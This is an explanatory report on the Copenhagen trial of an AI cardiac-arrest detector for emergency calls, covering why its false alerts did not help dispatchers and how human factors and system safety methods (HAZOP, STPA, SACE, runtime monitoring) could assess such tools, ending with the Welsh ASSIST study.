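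The model flagged 5,847 calls, of which 5,242 were eligible for randomisation. The researchers then excluded 4,588 of these, including 4,283 false alerts, meaning calls with no matching cardiac arrest in the registry. The other exclusions included repeat calls about the same incident, calls from the police, calls forwarded from other services, arrests that happened in front of an ambulance crew, and calls in which someone had already started resuscitation. That left 654 arrests, 318 in the alert group and 336 in the control group.

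Excluding seven-eighths of the randomised calls probably did little damage to the main result, although exclusions after randomisation can undo the balance between groups. The researchers had set the rules in advance, and whether a patient's heart has stopped doesn't depend on what is on a dispatcher's screen. But the exclusions also removed every call in which an alert could have misled a dispatcher. To measure how far false alerts swayed dispatchers, the researchers could have compared how often each group sent a full cardiac-arrest response to patients who weren't in arrest. They calculated only what would have happened if dispatchers had obeyed every alert.

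### What the alerts changed

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert suppressed (336 arrests) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | .15 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes | .90 |
| Dispatcher started instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | .47 |
| Average time to those instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes | .82 |

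None of these differences is statistically significant. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in recognition runs from 1.6 points worse with alerts to 6.8 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. (The 93.1 per cent comes from the counts. The paper's table has 93.7, which would fit 316 arrests instead of 318, but the conclusion is the same.)

The timing is stronger evidence that the alerts hardly affected what dispatchers did. Dispatchers in the alert group recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the warning appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared in the control group. In 22 calls, the model displayed a correct warning but the dispatcher still did not recognise the arrest.

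### Why more than four alerts in five were false

The model performed about as well on live calls as on the old recordings:

| | Model, 2014 recordings | Dispatchers, 2014 | Model, live calls | Dispatchers, live calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.4% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.9% | 33.0% | 17.8% | 55.8% |

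The dispatchers' positive predictive values are less certain than the model's because researchers have to decide when a dispatcher "suspected" an arrest. In the 2019 study, they did this by searching the dispatch logs for terms such as "arrest" and "lifeless".

A specificity of 97.4 per cent sounds excellent, but it produces mostly false alerts because arrests are so rare. The 169,049 live calls included 1,110 arrests, about one call in 152. The positive predictive value follows in three steps:

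- True alerts: 1,110 arrests × 0.850 = about 944.
- False alerts: 167,939 other calls × 0.026 = about 4,366.
- Positive predictive value: 944 ÷ (944 + 4,366) = 17.8 per cent.

The alert raises the probability of an arrest from 0.7 per cent to nearly 18 per cent, but more than four in five alerts are still false. For half the alerts to be true at the same sensitivity, the developers would have to raise the specificity to about 99.4 per cent, cutting false alerts by nearly four-fifths.

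Dispatchers learn from experience how far to trust the alerts. If each alert has an 82 per cent chance of being false, there is a 38 per cent chance that the first five a dispatcher sees are all false. When most warnings are wrong, people stop responding to them, which is usually called alert fatigue. In Copenhagen there were only about five visible alerts a day across the control room, so dispatchers were more likely to distrust the alerts than to be worn out by them.

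An alert is even less reliable when it contradicts the dispatcher's judgement, which is the only time it can catch an arrest the dispatcher would have missed. Across the two groups, the model flagged 54 arrests that the dispatcher never recognised, but it also raised 4,283 false alerts. The dispatchers' specificity of 99.6 per cent implies that they wrongly suspected an arrest in only about 670 calls, so at least 3,600 of the false alerts came when the dispatcher had correctly seen no arrest. Only one or two in every hundred alerts that contradicted the dispatcher were therefore correct.

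Dispatchers who learned to discount the warnings were therefore judging the odds correctly. Whether they made the right decision depends on the consequences of each mistake. Missing an arrest can lead to a death, while asking one more question about breathing takes a few seconds. Even the extra ambulances would have been manageable. Of the 4,283 patients who set off false alerts, 1,519 received less than a full cardiac-arrest response. Upgrading all of those responses would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens from 56,449 to 57,968, an increase of 2.7 per cent. This figure excludes the physician-staffed vehicles that the protocol also required, which may be harder to spare.

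### Which explanations could the trial test?

The trial compared showing dispatchers an alert with hiding it. It did not vary the alert itself or the dispatchers' training, so most explanations for the result remain conjecture.

There is some evidence of a ceiling effect, meaning that dispatchers were already doing too well to improve much. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points, roughly the gap between the model and dispatchers in the recordings. But that gap covered all arrests, and the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged. Dispatchers in the control group recognised 90.5 per cent of those, so a ten-point gain would have required them to recognise more than 100 per cent. The older data had already shown that there was limited room for improvement. In 2014, dispatchers recognised 655 of the 772 arrests that the model flagged,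 or 85 per cent, which left at most 15 points to gain.

The ceiling can't be the whole explanation, however. Dispatchers could have improved by 9.5 points but gained 2.6, if they gained anything. They also missed 22 arrests that they could have caught with the alert in front of them.

False alarms are a plausible reason the model's alerts failed to help dispatchers, and Blomberg and colleagues conclude that developers should improve its specificity. To test this explanation, they would have needed to vary the alert threshold so that some dispatchers saw fewer, more reliable alerts. Even with one threshold, they could have checked whether dispatchers heeded alerts less over the months.

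The researchers also regret not teaching dispatchers more about the alerts. The lack of training may well have mattered, but all the dispatchers worked under the same protocol, so the trial can't show what better training would have done. It also can't rule out that dispatchers who had seen alerts on some calls listened harder for arrests on others, which would improve the control group's results and shrink the difference. Dispatchers' overall sensitivity rose from 72.4 per cent in 2014 to 77.5 per cent in the trial, but other things could have changed in those years. Assigning whole shifts or control rooms to one group would limit this spillover.

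In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Hildt notes that nobody has studied empirically why the dispatchers didn't follow the alerts. She thinks it plausible that they lacked trust in the tool, partly because it gave no reason for its warnings, so they could not judge whether it was right. An alert that displayed the caller's words "he's making a funny noise" would at least show the dispatcher what to ask about next. It is unknown whether dispatchers would act on such an alert more often.

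The protocol may also have been part of the problem. In the 2019 paper, the flag was meant to prompt more questions. In the trial, dispatchers who heeded it had to send an ambulance and a physician immediately. Those who were unsure could only do that or carry on as before, although asking one more question would often have been sensible when only 18 per cent of warnings were correct.

### A Swedish trial in which advice seems to have helped

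Few other studies in emergency dispatch have measured how staff and model perform together. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for papers published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18. Eleven of these developed a model and tested it on past data, but not on independent data from elsewhere. Only two were randomised trials, including the Copenhagen trial.

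*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the other, from two sites in Sweden. When more patients were waiting than there were ambulances to send, dispatch nurses had to decide which of the adults they had already judged to be low priority should get the first available vehicle. For half of the patients, chosen at random, the nurses had a risk score from a machine-learning model. They prioritised correctly in 68.3 per cent of cases with the score and 62.5 per cent without it.

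The evidence for that gain is fragile. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63, which only just excludes no effect. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising "some concerns".

If the gain is real, the design of the task may explain why the Swedish dispatchers benefited. They already had to choose between patients, and the score was meant to inform that choice, whereas in Copenhagen the warning interrupted a conversation with a frightened caller. The Swedish dispatchers also had more room to improve, and scoring every patient doesn't produce false alarms. The two tasks differ in too many ways for a comparison of the trials to show which differences mattered.

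### Watching the work before designing the alert

Human factors specialists study questions like these before anyone runs a large trial, but AI safety projects often leave these specialists out. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 demonstrators, which are funded projects that try out assurance methods on particular systems, in settings from hospitals to quarries. Only one used a method for understanding the wider work system around the technology. Some used the term "human-centred" more loosely. One built a neural network to predict how drivers take back control of a self-driving car, and called its framework human-centred because it dealt with human behaviour and involved users in the evaluation.

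The one exception was a Welsh study of Corti's detector. Its protocol was published as *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022). Sujan and Habli both worked on the study, so they are presenting their own project as the model. Working in hindsight, Preston and colleagues also argue that several other projects would have benefited from studying the work system, including a fruit-picking robot project that may have missed hazards, but they have no comparison to prove it. The count is still informative because all 22 projects belonged to a programme devoted to assuring autonomous systems.

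Specialists begin by watching people work and interviewing them. The Welsh project organised its observations with a model called SEIPS (Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety), which covers people, tasks, tools and technology, the organisation, the physical environment and the external environment. An observer using it in a control room would ask how long a call-taker has been on shift, what she is typing when the alert appears, how many other windows are open on her screen, whether managers penalise her for long calls, how noisy the room is, and what targets the government has set for response times.

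*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is an early example of this kind of fieldwork. The researchers observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand to evaluate a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the back of the eye. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the clinics were in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, and the company worked with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health. The researchers were therefore evaluating technology that their own company was developing.

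The system was added to an existing screening process in which a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. Most nurses felt comfortable judging whether the disease was present, but their ability varied. Beede and colleagues describe social and environmental factors in the clinics that affected both the nurses' workflow and the model's performance. Tests run on stored photographs outside the clinics would have missed such factors.

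*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a later trial, partly funded by Google, in a national screening programme. Of the system's positive results, 79.2 per cent were correct, compared with 75.6 per cent for retina specialists. Its specificity was almost the same as the specialists' 95.5 per cent, which is lower than the Copenhagen detector's. Its alerts were still far more likely to be correct than the Copenhagen detector's, because the disease is much more common than cardiac arrest. The specialists' figures imply that about one patient in seven had the disease, whereas only one emergency call in 152 was a cardiac arrest. Even with these results, the researchers conclude that anyone introducing such a system must take workflows and local conditions into account.

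### Analysing the task and simulating it

Task analysis breaks a job into steps and identifies what a person knows at each step and how it can go wrong. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2021), a review of 32 studies, provides much of the material for such an analysis of cardiac-arrest calls. The biggest obstacle to recognising an arrest is agonal breathing, the gasping that can continue after the heart has stopped, which callers easily mistake for ordinary breathing. Dispatchers depend on the caller's description and tend to trust it until it proves wrong. In one study, callers had given contradictory information about the patient's consciousness in 54 per cent of the unrecognised arrests. In another, dispatchers were slower to recognise an arrest if they followed up the caller's main complaint before asking about consciousness and breathing.

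In Copenhagen the alert came after an average of 83 seconds, and dispatchers recognised the arrest about 20 seconds later, so many of them were probably already asking the right questions when the alert appeared. An alert shown in the first half minute if nobody had yet asked about breathing might change more calls. An on-screen checklist might do the same without machine learning.

Designers can try out such ideas before building them. In Wizard of Oz prototyping, a hidden person plays the part of the software, so staff respond as if it existed. Preston and colleagues describe a demonstrator that used the technique for decision-making tools in air traffic control. For an emergency call line, an actor could play the caller while a hidden researcher triggered the alerts. Different groups of call-takers could receive alerts with different wordings or timings.

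Simulation also gives researchers more cases to study, because a call-taker may handle only a few arrests a year but can face ten in a morning of simulated calls. But researchers have to keep the proportion of false alerts realistic. If most simulated alerts are true, participants will learn to trust them and will probably follow them more readily than they would at work.

Training dispatchers with simulated calls can also help, even without a detector. Kirby and colleagues cite research, including a randomised trial with 128 American dispatchers, in which such training improved recognition of cardiac arrests. A service deciding whether to buy an alert should compare it with spending the same money on training, not only with doing nothing.

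### Measuring reliance in both directions

Observers can measure workload by asking staff to rate a shift, or by timing how quickly they respond to a second task during a call. Measuring reliance means counting how often people follow the model and how often they reject it, both when it is right and when it is wrong. The Copenhagen trial measured how often dispatchers failed to follow correct alerts, but its published results don't show how often they followed false ones.

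Dispatchers can also over-rely on a model by assuming that no alert means no cardiac arrest. Of the 918 arrests in the 2014 recordings, dispatchers caught only 10 that the model missed. This is little evidence of what would happen if they left the listening to the software, because they were still asking their usual questions during those calls.

The model also fails on the calls where call-takers most need help. Lee and colleagues summarise a later analysis of the Copenhagen detector's errors, which found that the missed arrests often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who said that the patient was breathing normally, or language barriers. Dispatchers also often miss arrests because of misunderstandings about breathing. A call-taker who has come to treat the lack of an alert as reassurance would be most likely to be misled on these calls.

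Preston and colleagues describe similar problems in transport. A driver who hasn't been paying attention struggles to take over from an automated car, and people who supervise several automated ships from shore can lose skills and awareness of what is happening. A control room could test for this by switching the detector off without warning in a simulation and checking whether experienced users recognise arrests as well as they did before they had it.

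These measurements can guide the design of the alert. If call-takers ignore correct warnings, the designers can raise the threshold, show the phrase that triggered the alert or tie it to a particular question. If call-takers act on false warnings, the protocol can require them to confirm first that the patient is unconscious and not breathing normally. Training should also cover the base rate, so that a call-taker who has seen five false alerts in a row understands that this is normal and still questions the caller after the sixth. Feedback would also help, since call-takers can't judge how much to trust the alerts unless the service tells them which ones turned out to be cardiac arrests.

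### Small live studies before large trials

Simulated callers can't reproduce everything, so the next step is a short study on live calls. The software can first run with its alerts recorded but hidden. Then a few trained volunteers can see the alerts while an observer sits beside them. Such a study is too small to show whether more patients survive, but it can show whether the alert arrives in time, whether anyone notices it and what people do next.

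It would also help researchers plan the large trial. Suppose alerts could halve the share of flagged arrests that dispatchers miss, from 9.5 to 4.75 per cent. To detect this with the statistical standards that Blomberg and colleagues chose, researchers would need about 750 arrests in each group, more than twice as many as Blomberg and colleagues had. At the pace of the earlier trial, that would take roughly three years, so a service should first make sure that the alert is a good one.

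Running the model in Copenhagen for two months without showing dispatchers its alerts would have covered about 80 eligible cardiac arrests, enough to show that dispatchers already recognised most of the cases it flagged. It would probably also have revealed that the server was undersized.

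## How do systems engineers find hazards outside the model?

Tests on recorded calls can't reveal that a server is too small, because the weakness lies in the equipment around the model. Systems engineers look for such hazards before a service goes live by going through the whole system on paper, including its staff and procedures, and asking how it could harm someone. Two common methods are HAZOP, in which a team asks how each step of a process could go wrong, and STPA, in which engineers ask how the people and machines that control a process could fail to keep it safe.

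### HAZOP: questioning each step

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. People who know the process divide it into steps, write down what each step should achieve, and apply a fixed list of guide words to each step, such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". In a chemical plant, applying "more" to the flow through a pipe leads the team to ask what could cause too much flow, what would happen next and what would prevent it. Going through the list word by word is tedious, but it makes the team consider deviations nobody would otherwise have raised.

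Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, adapt the guide words to software that recognises objects. SACE is the York group's method for whole systems, while AMLAS covers the learned component. "More" can mean that the software reports two objects where there is one, and "part of" that it detects only part of an object. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest two new guide words, "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". The second refers to wrong information that people are likely to believe.

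Applied to a cardiac-arrest alert in an ambulance control room, the guide words might produce entries like these, which are invented for illustration:

| Step | Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software transcribes the call | Part of | It loses the first ten seconds, when the caller says her husband has collapsed | The model judges the call without its most telling words |
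| Software transcribes the call | Erroneous but credible | "He's not breathing" becomes "he's breathing" | A call-taker who glances at the transcript feels reassured |
| Model estimates the chance of an arrest | Intermittent | The estimate keeps crossing the threshold, so the alert flickers | The call-taker takes it for a glitch |
| Screen shows the alert | Other than | The alert appears beside a different call | One call-taker asks needless questions and another gets no warning |

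For each entry, the team would write down what could cause the deviation, what already guards against it and what else the control room needs. In response to the second entry, for example, the designers might hide the transcript or mark words with low confidence scores.

Hawkins and colleagues recommend HAZOP early in design, before engineers have chosen particular components. Later, engineers can list the known ways each component fails and the effect of each failure (failure modes and effects analysis), or trace an accident back through the combinations of events that could cause it (fault tree analysis). In *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) point out that engineers devised those two techniques for physical parts that break, and that the techniques work less well for software and people.

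A HAZOP team can also miss hazards that arise when every step goes as planned. Suppose the model raises one of its many false alerts, the screen displays it at once, and the call-taker follows the protocol by sending the nearest ambulance, which is the last one free. The next patient has to wait, even though no step deviated from its purpose.

### STPA: looking for unsafe control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits hazards of this kind better. The American engineer Nancy Leveson based it on the idea that safety is a control problem. People and machines keep a process within safe limits, and an accident can happen when their control is inadequate, even if nothing has broken. In *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) write that, on this view, a reliable system can be unsafe because it may consistently do the wrong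 thing. They add that operators' errors need to be explained by their working conditions.

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, divide the method into five steps:

1. Name the accidents to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back.
3. Go through each command, or "control action", and ask how it could be unsafe.
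4. Look for the causes of each unsafe control action.
5. Write safety requirements that prevent them.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. Somebody may fail to take it when it is needed, or take it when it does harm. It may come too early, too late or in the wrong order. Or it may last too long or stop too soon.

### A small STPA of a control room

This example is an illustration. The control room and the figures are invented, and a real analysis would need call-takers in the room.

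The accident to prevent is the death of a patient who could have survived. One hazard is a cardiac arrest that nobody recognises during the call. Another is having no ambulance free for an urgent patient because the last one went to somebody who didn't need it.

The caller is the only person in the control loop who can see and touch the patient. The call-taker controls the caller's actions through questions and instructions, and controls the ambulances by giving each call a priority. She relies on the caller's voice and her screen. The detector receives the same audio, and its only control action is to show an alert. It gets no information about whether she has seen the alert or has already asked about breathing. Managers control the call-taker's work through the script, her training and targets for call length. They learn how the calls ended from audits and hospital records, often weeks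 later. The vendor controls the detector through updates and the alert threshold, and knows only what the service passes on.

| How it is unsafe | Unsafe control action | A possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The call-taker doesn't ask about breathing, and the patient is in cardiac arrest | The detector is down, and she takes the lack of an alert to mean that it has found nothing | On the screen: show for every call whether the detector is analysing it |
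| Taken when it does harm | The call-taker sends the last free ambulance to a patient who isn't in arrest | The protocol tells her to upgrade the response after any alert | On the procedure: when few ambulances are free, first ask whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, and upgrade anyway if there is no clear answer within 20 seconds |
| Too late | The detector shows its alert after the call-taker has given the call a low priority | The model needs a long stretch of conversation before its estimate passes the threshold | On the model: flag at least 90 per cent of arrests within the first minute |
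| Stopped too soon | The call-taker stops giving chest-compression instructions before the crew arrives | The caller starts counting aloud, the model's estimate drops and the alert disappears | On staff: learn in training to stop only if the patient wakes or breathes normally, or the crew takes over |

Only one of the four requirements applies to the model, and the AMLAS argument for the same detector took that requirement as given.

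The requirement on staff is probably the weakest, because people forget their training and in a crisis may respond to what is on the screen. Engineers would first look for a design change, such as keeping each alert on the screen with the time it was raised.

Each unsafe control action also has more causes than the table shows. The call-taker might leave out the question about breathing because managers have shortened the script, believing that the software now covers cardiac arrests, or because she is over her target for call length. A light that shows whether the detector is running would not fix either problem. The new requirements can also create hazards. If the false-alert rate were the same as in Copenhagen, then for every 100 alerts, the two questions before an upgrade would prevent about 82 unnecessary responses but delay help to 18 patients in cardiac arrest by up to 20 seconds.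 Engineers therefore repeat the analysis after each change.

### How far to trust such an analysis

STPA has no step for confirming that a team has found all the hazards, and two teams may draw different control structures for the same service. Research on learned systems also has gaps. Qi and colleagues found 31 papers that applied STPA to such systems, most often to vehicles. Only one dealt with health care, and all but two modelled the system only in operation, although a model's errors may come from its data or training.

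To correct this, Qi and colleagues extend the control loops to include the people who collect data and train the model. In the ambulance example, the developer who chooses the recordings would become a controller, and leaving out all calls in which an interpreter speaks would be one of her unsafe control actions. They demonstrate the extension on an emergency-braking system for cars. Their control structure is larger than one from an earlier analysis, which should help engineers find more hazards, but the comparison doesn't show how many of the extra hazards matter.

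### Guidelines for clinicians who use diagnostic software

In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) applied STPA to software that helps clinicians diagnose disease from medical images. They chose STPA because they thought HAZOP and AMLAS do less to model how clinicians interpret and trust software's output. They left out data quality and algorithm errors to concentrate on how clinicians and the software interact.

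Their control structure contains five control actions: the software offers a diagnosis, the clinician can ask for clarification, a separate module explains the diagnosis, the clinician checks it, and she then makes the final decision. From these they derived 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could cause them. In one scenario, the clinician misreads an explanation that is technically correct because it doesn't match how she thinks about the disease.

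They condensed the results into six guidelines. Software should explain itself clearly, show its status and confidence, give further explanation on request, encourage clinicians to rely on it neither too much nor too little, point out when its explanations disagree, and avoid overloading people. The guidelines are sensible but general. Some of the constraints behind them restate the problem. For example, no engineer can build or test a requirement that the clinician "must not rely too heavily" on the software. The staff requirement in the control-room table has the same weakness. The list of losses also includes clinicians' loss of trust in the software, which is debatable because losing trust in unreliable software makes patients safer.

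Hagiwara and colleagues did make one guideline measurable. Several techniques can show which parts of an image influenced a model, and the team proposed warning clinicians when two of them disagree. On 40 images of moles and melanomas, they scored the overlap between the regions that two such techniques highlighted, from 0 for none to 1 for identical regions. The average was 0.13, and they treat anything up to 0.4 as low agreement. The reported average and spread imply that at least four in five images would trigger the warning. Their example of a case that should make a clinician look again scored 0.363, nearly three times the average. Clinicians would soon ignore a warning that appeared that often, as happened with the false alerts in Copenhagen. A comparison based on medical concepts instead of image regions gave higher agreement, 0.70 on a different scale. The team has built a prototype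 screen but has not yet tested it with clinicians.

### SACE: a safety case for the whole system

SACE covers the work that comes before AMLAS and the tests of the assembled system afterwards. It has eight stages, in which engineers:

1. describe what the system will decide for itself, the conditions in which it will work and the situations it will meet;
2. identify the decisions that could be dangerous in those situations;
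3. write the rules for safe behaviour of the system as a whole, which Hawkins and colleagues call the safe operating concept;
4. divide those rules among the subsystems, then among their parts;
5. design the system so that it can meet them;
6. look for ways in which that design could still cause harm;
7. plan for the system leaving its intended conditions;
8. verify the result by testing, simulation or mathematical proof.

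One example is an insulin pump that adjusts its own dose. It can raise, lower or maintain the rate of insulin delivery, or stop it. For each choice, engineers consider both the patient's true blood sugar and the level the pump has registered. In one dangerous combination, the patient's blood sugar rises and the pump registers the rise correctly but keeps the rate the same. Showing that the pump measures blood sugar accurately would not rule out this hazard.

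Another requirement in the example is that the pump's alarms must not unnecessarily distract intensive-care nurses from other tasks. A distraction may endanger a patient in the next bed who isn't connected to the pump, and studying the model that sets the dose would not reveal that hazard.

SACE also has gaps. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it for systems that decide without direct human control, whereas an alert only advises. It does allow for people and software to share responsibility, and the University of York's launch announcement, *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* (2022), gives clinical support tools as an example. An ambulance service could probably use the method if it treated the call-taker and the detector together as the system. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) criticises SACE for encouraging engineers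 to test a wide range of scenarios but offering little guidance on how. Some adaptations exist for particular industries, including SACRED for railways, which *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes. SACRED also includes a safe operating concept.

SACE also leaves engineers to define how safe is safe enough. Hawkins and colleagues cite a UK Law Commission consultation that asked whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. They add that the people who accept a risk are often not the people who bear it, and want the basis for the decision documented and communicated. In an ambulance service, callers and their patients bear the risk.

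### Recognising when conditions no longer hold

Engineers have to choose how finely to describe the operating conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, where conditions that mention only "people" would miss the difference between adults and children. Similarly, the condition "calls in English" may be too coarse if the model does worse with children who ring for help. However, each new distinction adds combinations to test.

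The system must also detect when it has left those conditions. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow, and that can't detect when sleet has become snow. A control room has the same problem when a caller mixes two languages, or passes the phone to a neighbour who speaks a third. Language-identification software is usually learned too, and the National Academies committee warns that such detectors make errors of their own. The model may also miss an unfamiliar input, because a neural network learns only the features it needs for its training task, and an input that is new in some other respect can be processed as if it were ordinary.

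Engineers can allow for this by building in margins. If a drone can fly safely in winds of up to 15 km/h, its software can treat 12 km/h as the limit. They can also stop the system from switching on and off repeatedly near the boundary. In the control room, the detector could switch off after a doubtful stretch of a call and stay off until the call ends.

### Monitors that run alongside the model

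A runtime monitor is separate software that checks a running system against set limits. Hawkins and colleagues say it should be independent of the components it checks, although it may use the same inputs. A second copy of the model would add little, because both copies would fail on the same calls.

Deciding what the monitor should check is hard. It can check that audio is arriving, that the transcription is keeping pace with the conversation, and that the number of alerts is normal. It can't check whether the patient's heart has stopped, because software that could do that reliably would replace the detector.

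Counting alerts in Copenhagen would reveal some faults but miss others. The detector there flagged about 12 calls a day, or 84 a week, and chance alone would usually move the weekly total up or down by about nine. If a fault halved the number of alerts, the total would fall to about 42 and the monitor would detect the change within a week. But if an update made the model miss half of the cardiac arrests it used to catch, while raising as many false alerts as before, the total would fall by only seven or eight, because fewer than one alert in five was true. Nobody could distinguish that drop from chance, so the service would have to compare alerts with hospital records to catch the failure.

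### Working without the model

Engineers also plan what happens when the model is unavailable or outside its intended conditions. The system can carry on in narrower conditions, do less in the same conditions, or both. A passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors can drive slowly to a safe place. A control room whose Welsh transcription has failed could restrict the detector to calls in English.

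A fallback needs its own hazard analysis. In another SACE example, if the insulin pump loses its connection to the patient's records, it must keep the dose the same until the connection returns or a clinician steps in. The pump also kept the dose the same in the dangerous combination described above, when the patient's blood sugar was rising. The fallback is therefore safe only if a clinician comes soon enough.

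If a cardiac-arrest detector fails, the obvious fallback is the ordinary script of questions. This works best if call-takers use the full script on every call, even when the detector is working, because an outage then removes only one source of information. If the service has shortened the script because it has the detector, an outage will force call-takers back to a procedure they no longer practise, probably during a busy shift.

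### Override that comes in time

Many designs rely on a person to step in when the software goes wrong. This helps only if the person can notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that a driver takes around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. At 70 miles an hour, the car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

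A call-taker is in a better position than that driver because she is already talking to the caller, but she loses much of this advantage if she has left the question of breathing to the detector.

An override can itself be unsafe if the software is right and the person overruling it doesn't understand what it is doing. In the control room, a call-taker may dismiss a correct alert because the caller has described the patient's gasping as breathing. Unclear authority makes such decisions harder. If managers tell call-takers that the decision is theirs but discipline anyone who overrules a correct alert, call-takers will learn to obey every alert, and the managers will have unintentionally removed the human check.

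### An assistant for air traffic controllers

Stroeve and colleagues' framework, from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR and a British human factors specialist, covers ten areas: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, and effects on society and on the environment. In a seven-step cycle, assessors examine critical scenarios, rate each area acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, and weigh the combined result, including its uncertainties. The developers then either change the design or move it to a more advanced stage, where assessors repeat the cycle in greater detail.

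Stroeve and colleagues illustrate the framework with the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, software that helps air traffic controllers put aircraft in order. It has reached level 5 to 6 on the nine-level scale of technology readiness, which roughly means a prototype tried in realistic conditions but not in live service. They say the lessons so far are qualitative, because no AI system with a comparable degree of automation is yet in operational use in aviation. The case shows that assessors can apply the framework to a real design, but it can't show whether they would find hazards that a HAZOP or an STPA would miss.

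Rating the areas together lets developers find out, before a redesign becomes expensive, whether a change that helps one area harms another. But a merely tolerable safety rating may pass because the software is good for efficiency, which is often the reason for buying it. An air traffic service or a control room would have to set its minimum level of safety before looking at the other ratings.

### Drift towards higher risk

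Even a thorough analysis describes a system at one moment. Delfos and colleagues draw on the claim from system safety that systems tend to become less safe over time, as precautions wear away and circumstances change. They interviewed twelve Dutch professionals who design, manage or supervise machine-learning systems for public decisions, and compared the risks they described with those expected from the theory. This drift was missing from the interviews, as were explicit safety goals and limits, attention to organisational factors in the design, and structures for keeping the system under control.

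The interviews can't confirm the theory. Delfos and colleagues started from the hypothesis that it fits machine learning best, so they counted risks that interviewees mentioned as support for it and risks that interviewees left out as oversights. Twelve people in one country are also a small sample, and nobody measured whether any system had become more dangerous. The study is better evidence that some of the people responsible for these systems don't think about drift than it is that drift occurs.

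The mechanism is still plausible, because each step can look reasonable. In a control room, managers might lower the alert threshold after a missed arrest, which produces more false alerts, and call-takers then become less attentive to alerts. After a year without a serious incident, managers might shorten the script, and new staff never learn the old one. The original safety case then no longer describes the service.

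A service can check for drift by going back to Leveson's conditions for effective control. For a call-taker, this means knowing what the alert is for, being able to act on it, having a realistic idea of how often it is wrong, and being able to see whether the detector is running. Observers could test all four in an afternoon and repeat the test after every change to the software, script or staffing.

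Managers also need staff to report near misses. Delfos and colleagues describe a trade-off between accountability and safety, because assigning blame after an accident does little to explain how the system allowed it. A call-taker who expects punishment for ignoring a correct alert has good reason not to report that she nearly ignored one.

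## What work falls to IT staff, and why did it take up most of a Welsh project?

Engineers can analyse a control room without hearing any emergency calls, but to check that a detector meets the requirements they write, they need recordings of real callers, computers to run the software on and a connection to the telephone system. IT and information governance staff have to provide these safely and lawfully. The Welsh study of Corti's cardiac-arrest detector lasted two years, and most of that time was spent working out who could use the recordings and how.

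### The plan for a Welsh safety case

The study, called ASSIST, was the idea of Nigel Rees, head of research at the Welsh Ambulance Service. According to the University of York's *More than research*, work that colleagues in Copenhagen presented at a conference inspired him to contact the human factors specialist Mark Sujan. The study started in December 2020 and was funded by a York research programme. LifeStories Magazine's *Using AI to reduce risks of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests in Wales* (2022) lists the other partners as Corti, the University of York and two consultancies, Human Factors Everywhere (Sujan's employer) and Thimbleby Works.

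The partners wanted to learn what ambulance staff thought about the detector's safety and to write a clinical safety case for using it in Wales. For the first aim, Sujan and colleagues planned 15 to 20 telephone interviews with call-takers, paramedics, managers, risk managers, trainers and IT staff. They would ask how the detector might change people's work, how much it should do without them, what training they would need, what would make them more or less confident in it, and how the service should investigate an incident that involved it. Staff could answer in Welsh. IT staff were best placed to answer one question in *ASSIST*, the Health Research Authority's public summary of the study, about how the tool would work with the service's other systems.

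For the safety case, the team would analyse the hazards of the whole control room, turn them into requirements for the detector and its screen, and test both with staff in a simulated control room. They also planned to examine how Corti had chosen its training data and who had built the model. They would not connect the detector to live calls. Sujan and colleagues noted that developers and regulators usually negotiate what counts as "acceptably safe", so they gave the document the more modest aim of setting out the risks openly.

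### Why the Danish results might not hold

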